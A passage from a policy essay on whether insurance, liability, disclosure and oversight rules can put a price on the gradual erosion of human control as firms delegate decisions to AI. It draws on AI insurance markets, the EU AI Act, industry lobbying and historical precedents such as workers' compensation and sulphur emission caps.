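If all thousand firms use the same model, it either works for everyone or fails for everyone. Insurers call this *correlated loss*. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion. Expected losses are $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve when the firms share a model. The table assumes that investors want an 8% yearly return for providing that reserve.

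| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Bill in a very bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Reserve needed beyond expected losses | $10 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $0.8 million | $79 million |
| Premium per firm, before running costs | about $11,000 | about $89,000 |

The second premium is about 9% of the maximum payout, which is very high. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for insurance against technology companies' professional errors.

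The extra $78,000 is the closest an ordinary premium comes to a charge for structural harm. No firm in the example is careless, and each pays more only because it depends on the same model as the others. Each additional firm that uses the model raises the worst possible bill by $1 million, so an insurer could charge that firm for the increase.

Such a premium could reward a firm for keeping skilled people. If trained staff could take over enough work during an outage to halve the firm's loss, its premium would fall by about $45,000, which might pay for part of a salary. With separate models, the same staff would lower the premium by only about $5,000. But the firm might earn the same discount through a standby contract with a second AI supplier, even if none of its staff knew how to do the work.

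Insurers have mostly responded to this risk by limiting cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies reliance on a few underlying models as the clearest new limit to what insurers can cover. Claims can also multiply inside one firm. In an example from *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), a badly calibrated vision system approves an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims.

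### Exclusions since January 2026

Most business policies were written before generative AI spread and don't mention it, so insurers have covered many AI losses by default. Lyons explains that lawyers call this "silent AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, argues that insurers haven't priced most of this exposure. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the report estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in conventional policies. Rosanes adds that some in the industry think the warnings may be overstated, because AIUC sells an alternative to those policies.

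Insurers can now remove this cover with an *exclusion*, a clause that takes a type of loss out of a policy. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what each removes:

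- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies that cover products and completed work.

All three exclusions define generative AI broadly. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that a credit score is a response, but it usually wouldn't need to. A wrongly refused loan causes no injury or property damage, so general liability policies wouldn't cover it.

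The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a claimant's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

State regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage, according to a report in The Information that PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* summarises. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have filed for AI exclusions. But insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its own. CSIS adds that no institution has a national map of what businesses can and can't insure, so nobody knows how much cover has disappeared.

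### Small policies and large lawsuits

A few insurers offer cover designed for AI. The table draws on the Geneva Association, CSIS and Big "I".

| Insurer | What it pays for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when an AI system misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Munich Re assesses the system first |
| Armilla | AI errors, underperformance and regulatory violations | $25 million per customer |
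| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million per customer, with certification |
| AXA XL | Contaminated training data, unauthorised use of material and regulatory violations | Covers a firm's own AI projects but may not cover services such as ChatGPT |
| Testudo | Claims over errors, defamation, injury and damage from generative AI | Won't yet insure AI developers |

AIUC comes closest to the fire-code model. It insures customers that meet its own standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check them every quarter. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (Fortune, 2025). A standard like this could require a person to approve certain actions, but AIUC would gain from that requirement only if it reduced payouts.

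AI developers could lose far more than these policies cover. CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, five times as much, and its insurance didn't fully cover it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic also warned investors that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the insurance market can cover.

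Developers pass part of their risk to customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though it protects customers against some copyright claims. A clinic that pays OpenAI $20,000 a year could recover at most $20,000 for most kinds of failure. If the clinic's own insurer excludes AI, the clinic must cover any loss above that amount itself.

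### What makes AI hard to insure

The Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia and colleagues single out three that AI fails:

- **Maximum possible loss.** The worst case must be small enough for the insurer to survive, but one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of firms.
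- **Average loss.** A typical claim should be moderate and fairly predictable. AI has already cost companies anything from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion.
- **Information asymmetry.** The insurer needs to know roughly as much about the risk as the customer does, but it often can't see which model a firm uses or whether anyone checks the output.

CSIS's paper is inconsistent here, and in one place lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The Geneva Association considers loss frequency a problem, but expects insurers to have enough claims in the medium term to estimate it. The Association also calls its own grading subjective.

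The other six criteria cover whether losses are random and frequent enough, whether insurers can charge adequate premiums and offer acceptable limits, and whether the insurance is lawful and consistent with public policy. More data could help with the first three criteria and several of these six.

Insurers want losses to be accidental and to have a definite time, place, amount and cause, so more data wouldn't make control erosion insurable. A bank replaces its loan officers with AI on purpose, and nobody can name the day the public lost control of lending. The Geneva Association's assessment explicitly excludes societal risks, such as declining public trust.

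A related difficulty is that insurers may not have to pay even when many people can show individual harm from a widely used product. In February 2026, according to CSIS, a Delaware judge decided that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims that its products were addictive.

### Do exclusions make firms more careful?

Excluding AI losses from an insurance policy can work as a price signal. If an insurer pays for every AI failure and charges the same premium however careful the firm is, the firm has little reason to spend money on safety. Economists call this *moral hazard*. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the firm bears them itself and gains from every failure it prevents. The signal is weaker for a firm that can't pay, like the start-up in the liability example, because it can't lose more than it owns.

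Exclusions also end monitoring, because an insurer that will never pay for AI losses has no reason to inspect a customer's systems, set conditions or collect data on failures. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies equally whether a firm reviews all of its decisions or none.

CSIS mainly objects that exclusions will slow useful adoption, because many customers refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. It compares this to the 2012 sanctions on Iran, when Western governments cut off liability insurance for tankers that carried Iranian oil. Most major ports wouldn't accept uninsured tankers, so Iran's exports plummeted. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, more than 90% said they needed insurance against AI-related losses, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

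But CSIS accepts that most current policies still cover AI, so the slowdown is a forecast. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that such worries would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies pay some AI claims, and said a specialist market should develop, as one did for cyber risks.

Slower adoption might reduce control erosion, but exclusions are a crude way to get it. A clinic that wants AI to help its nurses could lose the same cover as one that wants to replace them. Large companies can also insure themselves, often through a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If small firms give up AI while large ones continue, customers may move to the large firms, leaving fewer people and fewer companies to make decisions.

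### The case for compulsory insurance

Some researchers want governments to require AI companies to buy insurance. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the rules for nuclear power. He expects insurers' scrutiny to push developers to invest in safety. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) supports compulsory cover for some uses of AI. This insurance would provide money for victims, and firms that met safety standards could pay lower premiums.

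Trout, who works at AIUC, warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If lawmakers made thousands of firms buy policies of about $100 million and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would give each firm little scrutiny and wait for claims before working out what to charge. Large AI companies would use captives, insurers that they own, which have no reason to be stricter than the parent company.

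Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and couldn't use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover. Governments could encourage the developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers refused. Each developer in a mutual would bear part of the cost of its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to monitor those rivals.

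Trout lists harm from the widespread use of AI agents among the risks that insurers should not be able to exclude. Such coverage could include thousands of agents failing together. But if the agents all worked well and people lost influence, nobody would have a claim.

Another of Trout's arguments is more relevant to control erosion. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on measures such as the size of a company's operations and the industries that use its products, discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity. This is a reply to critics who say insurers will rely on such measures because they can't judge how safe a particular AI company is. A premium that rose with each decision a firm delegated to AI would be a marginal charge. For the bank, though, the average premium in the table is only €1.70 per application, compared with the €30 it saves by not having a loan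 officer decide.

### Have insurers made firms safer?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record is discouraging. Insurers wrote the first policies in the late 1990s and later excluded digital losses from many ordinary policies. The specialist market took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, which CSIS summarises, that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers more secure. Their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. They may also have helped finance further attacks by reimbursing ransom payments.

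Some cyber insurers made customers adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout cites this as evidence that insurers can improve conduct even when they can't calculate each customer's risk precisely. But this is a specific measure that an insurer can easily check, and it is much harder to check whether a loan officer still knows how to assess an application.

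In other industries, insurance's effect on safety has depended on the type of risk. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

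Nuclear insurers cover a few large risks, so one inspection can prevent an enormous loss. They also face little competition. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival with a lower premium. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The specialist AI policies are all smaller than that.

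This evidence suggests that insurers could improve conduct at a few large AI developers, but are less likely to do so across thousands of ordinary firms that each delegate a little more to AI every year.

### Three proposed repairs

CSIS proposes several ways to make AI easier to insure. The first is a national incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year because the system removes identifying details and gives them some protection from penalties. The AI database would accept similar voluntary reports, and a new law would require firms to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

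Control erosion would produce few reports, because it can happen without anything going wrong. But insurers also need to know how many decisions AI systems make. A bank's AI that makes 100 serious mistakes a year has an error rate of 10% if it makes 1,000 decisions and 0.1% if it makes 100,000. To calculate such rates across an industry, insurers would have to count delegated decisions, which no public body currently does. The Lloyd's Market Association found in 2025 that insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. If they collected more, a government could use the totals to monitor control erosion or set an automation tax. Firms might understate their use to lower their premiums, but an insurer could refuse to pay a claim if it found that the customer had lied.

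The second repair is to license independent organisations that would verify firms' AI systems for insurers and courts. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and firms that pass verification will be able to use the result as evidence in lawsuits. The state sets the outcomes, and the verifiers develop the tests for them. Fathom, the non-profit that devised this model, also funded CSIS's paper.

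Weil shares Haykel's worry about lenient certifiers and compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a public body would license the verifiers, and that bills such as Ohio's would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still depend on fees from their customers.

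Verifiers could help with control erosion if the state required the right outcome from firms, such as passing the week-long AI-free drill described earlier. The requirement would have to come from the state because insurers would have little reason to request that test unless outages were expensive.

The third repair is a government backstop for catastrophic losses. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers refused to cover nuclear power on their own. CSIS describes three layers: each plant operator buys private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after a serious accident, and the federal government backs both. The AIUC-led report suggests about $500 million of private cover for AI, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

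The industry layer is useful because it makes companies pay for risks they share. If ten developers had to contribute equally to a $20 billion fund after a disaster, each would owe up to $2 billion for a rival's mistake. The government layer could instead encourage developers to take more risks, because they pay less than the true cost of those risks if taxpayers cover the largest losses without charging for it. The AIUC-led report warns that the American backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy in this way.

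A backstop would also be harder to design for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one safety regulator, while firms have built AI into millions of business processes. Congress would have to define which events qualified, and a gradual loss of influence has no event that an official could certify. Even after a sudden event, the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion loss.

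Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue high-interest bonds whose buyers lose money if a predefined AI disaster occurs. In principle, a bond could pay out when an index of human influence fell below a certain level, so nobody would have to prove a loss. The index would still have the measurement problems described earlier. It would also depend on every firm's conduct, so a developer could barely lower its own interest bill by acting with restraint.

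### Giving insurers something to pay for

Insurers could help price part of control erosion if legislators first created a cost for them to cover. American mining companies, for example, must restore the land they mine and provide a financial guarantee that they will. A similar law could let a regulator order a bank to restore its ability to assess loans without AI, and require the bank to insure against that cost.

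Suppose restoring that ability would cost €5 million if the bank had no trained loan officers, but only €0.5 million if people still handled a third of applications. If the regulator had a 2% chance of issuing an order each year, the bank's expected annual cost would be €100,000 in the first case and €10,000 in the second. An insurer could therefore offer the bank a discount of about €90,000 a year for having people handle a third of applications.

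However, keeping loan officers in practice would cost about €1 million a year, based on the earlier estimate of €10 per application. The discount would cover that only if the regulator issued such orders about once every four or five years. A bank with a lower chance of an order would save money by paying the higher premium and letting the officers go.

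## Which parts of the problem do all four instruments miss?

Suppose the bank in the earlier examples replaces all but six of its about 45 loan officers with AI agents and keeps the six as reviewers. The agents handle all 100,000 applications a year, their mistakes cost applicants a third as much as the officers' did, and they show no bias. All four instruments are in force, and the bank obeys every rule.

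The oversight duty makes the bank pay its reviewers and keep logs. Liability makes it compensate applicants whom the agents wrongly refuse. A disclosure law makes it report the lost jobs, and an insurer covers the claims. The table combines the invented costs used so far, adds €20,000 a year for reporting and puts the cost of the AI at almost nothing. Liability has no row because the insurer pays the claims and recovers the money through the premium.

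| Yearly cost to the bank | Loan officers | AI agents, instruments separate | AI agents, instruments linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding or reviewing | €3,000,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Insurance premium | €375,000 | €170,000 | €45,000 |
| Reporting | – | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Total | €3,375,000 | €590,000 | €465,000 |

When the instruments are separate, the insurer can't see the reviews, so it charges as if nobody checked the agents. When they are linked, the insurer can see from the logs that reviewers catch 90% of mistakes, so it expects claims of €10,000 instead of €100,000. Better data also let it cut its margin for uncertainty from €50,000 to €15,000.

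Suppose the change costs each of the EU's roughly 450 million people one cent a year in lost influence, or €4.5 million in all. The bank saves only about €2.8 million a year, but it still goes ahead because none of the public's loss appears in its accounts. Linking the instruments makes the switch more attractive by €125,000 a year, because the linked premium is lower when the bank makes fewer mistakes, and the agents make few.

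### Do the instruments work better together?

The four instruments can reinforce one another when the harm comes from an ordinary mistake. If a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, oversight logs can give the applicant evidence for a claim, and the threat of claims gives the bank a reason to buy insurance. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes linking disclosure to insurance through auditable risk scores for each AI system. Insurers could use the scores to set premiums, refuse cover to uncertified systems and demand that a certificate be withdrawn after an incident. A firm that couldn't get insurance would struggle to use the system.

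Most companies have little to put into such a score. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 12.4% had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters adds that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments.

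Better records still wouldn't extend the instruments to the erosion of control because, as Trout notes, insurers can regulate only what liability covers. Legislators would first have to attach a cost to lost influence.

### Governments that use AI

A welfare ministry that replaces its caseworkers with AI faces even less pressure than the bank. Citizens who dislike what it discloses can't switch to a rival ministry, and governments often cover their own losses instead of buying insurance. When a court orders a ministry to pay damages, the money comes from taxpayers, the people the charge is supposed to protect. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and the public paid for the refunds.

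Governments may also want the effect that a charge is meant to discourage. The bank doesn't care whether the public loses influence, but a ruler might welcome it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials can build independent power bases or challenge orders they think are wrong, while tightly controlled AI systems do neither. Soldiers and police officers restrain a government because they might refuse an order, but the value of that restraint doesn't appear in any budget.

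The EU AI Act covers many public uses of AI, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, but it exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission explains that this exemption applies regardless of who operates the system. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says that negotiators settled the exemption in the final stages, and that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw. It adds that other laws may limit the exemption's effect. The word "exclusively" should also narrow it, since a system that also does routine police work wouldn't qualify.

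Police use of AI can grow quickly even without a formal exemption. By 2023, American police had run nearly a million facial recognition searches with Clearview AI's software, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*. The campaign group Statewatch warns in *Automating Authority* that the EU is building infrastructure for police and border AI with little public scrutiny. Parliaments, public auditors and constitutional courts can restrain such uses, but they do so by forbidding or exposing them, and rarely by putting a price on them.

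### Delegation that wrongs nobody

The AI Act's duties for deployers also don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Suppose a borrower tells her AI agent to find the cheapest mortgage, and it negotiates with the bank's agent and gets her a good loan in ten minutes. The bank must oversee its agent, but she has no duty to oversee hers and wouldn't want one.

If millions of borrowers have AI agents deal with banks for them, fewer customers will ask to speak to a person or complain about how the bank treats them. Fewer will also see what banks disclose. Even a borrower who would pay more for a bank where people decide on loans will never see that bank's label if her agent compares only interest rates.

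People can delegate political and cultural choices in the same way, for example by asking an assistant how to vote. Each person consents and may get good advice, so nobody has a claim and an insurer has nothing to cover. A government could tax the company that provides the assistant, but it would have to decide which kinds of help to discourage, since voters may use the assistant to understand a ballot measure or may copy its answer without reading the question.

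A charge on every delegated choice could even block a remedy that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, which is to develop AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with faster AI competitors. If such delegates worked, citizens who used them might have more influence than those who refused.

### Rules that stop at the border

Strict rules in one place can spread to others or drive activity away. The hope that European rules will spread rests on the "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains that other governments may copy EU rules, and companies may adopt them worldwide because the European market is too large to give up.

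Companies based outside the EU that cite the AI Act make up about 3% of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data, or fewer than 100 firms. Only 13% of companies have a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cite the Act, and 47% of the companies that cite it have their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari presents the 47% figure as evidence that the rules are spreading, but the group is small, and many of these firms may be legally bound by the Act because it applies to foreign firms whose systems or outputs reach people in the EU.

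A company can also comply only where it has to. Some American technology firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. Companies are especially likely to limit human review this way. A bank that pays €4 to review each European application saves €4 every time it skips the review elsewhere. A developer that builds a stop button into its software, however, will probably sell the same version everywhere, since removing the button saves nothing. The parts of an oversight law that preserve jobs, such as human review, are therefore the least likely to spread beyond the EU.

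Evidence that regulation drives AI products away is limited too. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act was a cause. No publicly released model was late or missing in the first five months of 2026. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it delayed its Siri AI in the EU in June 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

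These figures can't show how firms would respond to a serious charge for control erosion. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models weren't enforceable during the period GovAI studied, and its high-risk duties still don't apply. GovAI also counted model releases, whereas control erosion depends on where firms use the models. A German manufacturer that had to keep people in its purchasing department might lose orders to a foreign rival that didn't, even if both could buy the same model on the same day.

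Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least influence. Other countries would then have to choose between restraint and keeping up. Lawsuits offer little help across borders. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. A citizen who lost influence because of automation in another country would have no case against either kind of company.

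### Harm that payment cannot repair

A yearly charge of €4.5 million on the bank would cover the public's loss only if that loss ended when the bank rehired its loan officers. If nobody is left who can assess a loan or teach the skill, the loss continues whatever the bank does. Over 40 years it would total €180 million before discounting. The bank should therefore pay an extra €18 million when it takes a step that has a 10% chance of making the loss permanent.

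None of the four instruments makes the bank pay more at that point. Courts act only after damage occurs, and insurers base premiums on expected claims. Disclosure filings may make the step look trivial, because the bank reported 39 lost jobs when it automated but doesn't have to file a layoff notice when the last six reviewers retire. The oversight duty does forbid the bank from running the system without a competent overseer, but someone can be competent to supervise the software and still be unable to do the work without it.

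Compensation fails for another reason when the harm is to a whole society. To collect damages, people need courts that will rule for them and a government that will enforce the ruling. Courts and enforcement are among the usual ways of correcting mistakes, which Kulveit and colleagues worry gradual disempowerment would undermine. A firm that expected the public to lose the power to collect damages would also have little reason to worry about owing them.

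If a government prices the risk too early, on the other hand, it may stop useful automation to prevent a loss that never comes. It could reduce both dangers by paying directly to keep automation reversible, for example by funding people to keep practising skills that firms no longer want. This would be public spending, so firms would bear the cost only if the government taxed them to fund it.

### The firms that would pay help to write the rules

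Whether the bank's review costs €4 or €0.11 depends largely on technical standards, which industry plays a large part in writing. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. About 55% of its 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), according to Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

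The European Commission told an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman that it monitors the work and will assess each standard before giving it legal effect. But its officials only observe the drafting, and it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements. It had also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee needs companies' expertise, so their presence isn't improper, but it means that the people who decide what counts as a review often work for firms that would pay for it.

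Industry also lobbied to change the law. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, asked the EU to delay parts of the AI Act until at least 12 months after standards or guidance were ready, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) lists such demands alongside the Commission's proposals. It puts the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. The standards were late, so the match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the proposed delay.

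The same analysis gives an example similar to the bank's case. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that data protection law's limits on automated decisions apply to credit scores. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, asked lawmakers to allow automated decisions with safeguards, and the Commission's proposal moved in that direction. Insurers automate their own decisions, so they can't be expected to defend human decision-makers.

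In the United States, AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). One network, Leading the Future, got most of its money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such spending aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. A rival network, Public First, received money from Anthropic's chief executive and says it wants tighter rules.

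The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. He had written an AI bill in New York's legislature and lost in June, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The spending may not have decided the race, since some of it supported him, but other legislators will have noticed it.

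Firms have the advantage because each has far more at stake than any one citizen. Suppose a law made 1,000 banks have staff, not software, decide a third of loan applications, at a cost of €1 million a year per bank. The banks would lose €1 billion a year, more than six times what the digital industry spends on EU lobbying. If each bank's automation costs every citizen one cent a year, the law could save each citizen at most €10 a year. Citizens have up to €4.5 billion a year at stake in total, but few would follow a dispute about lending standards for €10.

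Kulveit and colleagues expect evasion for the same reason. The more profit a firm loses to a limit on AI, the more it gains by evading that limit, which is partly why they consider such limits stopgaps. Their warning that a remedy can shift the burden elsewhere applies to all four instruments. These rely on legislatures, courts and an informed public to make up for people's declining influence in the economy, but AI may be weakening people's influence in those areas too. Giving voters more direct power wouldn't necessarily help, because it would make the state more vulnerable to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

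So far, voters have shown more independence than this argument suggests. Sledge found that the AI groups cut back as public anger over data centres and jobs grew, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. They still lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But voters were reacting to harms they could see, and legislators respond to such harms too. More than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign media, but in March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein found little legislation on the economic effects of automation.

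### How pollution and workplace injury acquired a price

Industries also fought charges for pollution and workplace injuries, but lost often enough that governments made them pay for part of the harm. In the nineteenth century, an injured American worker usually had to prove in court that the employer had been careless, and could lose the case if a fellow worker had caused the accident. From the 1910s, states made employers pay fixed compensation regardless of who was at fault. Insurers charged many larger employers more if their workers had more accidents, so each additional injury added to those employers' costs.

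Many employers supported the change. Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor (2000), in *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, explain that lawsuits had become more expensive and less predictable, so employers, workers and insurers could all expect to gain from a settled system. The new system's effects on safety varied. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1990), in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks*, estimated that deaths at work would be as much as a third higher without it. But in an earlier study, Fishback found that coal mining deaths rose after states introduced it, perhaps because supervisors couldn't easily watch miners and the miners had less to lose from an accident.

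Power companies once shifted the burden of their sulphur pollution in a way that resembles the shift Kulveit and colleagues fear. After the United States set limits on local air pollution in 1970, the companies built taller chimneys. The air near the plants improved, but the wind carried the sulphur dioxide elsewhere, where it fell as acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped the plants' total emissions and required a permit for every ton, as measured by monitors in the chimneys. By 2010 these plants' emissions had fallen by about two thirds, though other rules and cheaper low-sulphur coal contributed.

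The table compares the conditions that helped in these two cases with those for control erosion.

| Condition | Workplace injury | Sulphur pollution | Control erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit to count | An injured worker | A ton of sulphur dioxide | None agreed |
| Damage people can see | Deaths and injuries | Acidified lakes | Layoffs, but not lost influence |
| Businesses that gain from a price | Insurers, and employers tired of lawsuits | Producers of low-sulphur coal | Firms that keep staff, and auditors |
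| People keep the power to demand a price | Yes, because factories needed workers | Yes | Less and less, if the thesis is right |

The lack of a unit of measurement is a serious obstacle, but governments could start with a rough substitute such as tokens or reviewed decisions. A tax on automated firms would also help some of their competitors, such as a law office that still employs people. Public First's donors show that even AI developers disagree about regulation.

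Carbon dioxide may be a closer comparison than sulphur, because its harm is global, builds up over decades and is partly irreversible. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* found that carbon taxes and permit schemes covered only about 28% of global emissions, even though every ton can be counted and scientists have warned governments about the harm for generations. The EU has started to apply its carbon price to imports such as steel and cement, which reduces the advantage of producing them elsewhere. An equivalent charge for AI would require customs officers to know how many of a foreign supplier's decisions were made by people.

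The last row of the table shows the biggest difference. New York passed a compulsory compensation law for dangerous jobs in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down in March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory killed 146 workers. In 1913 voters amended the state constitution to allow such a law, and the legislature passed a new one. Workers could get the judges overruled because politicians needed their votes and employers needed their labor.
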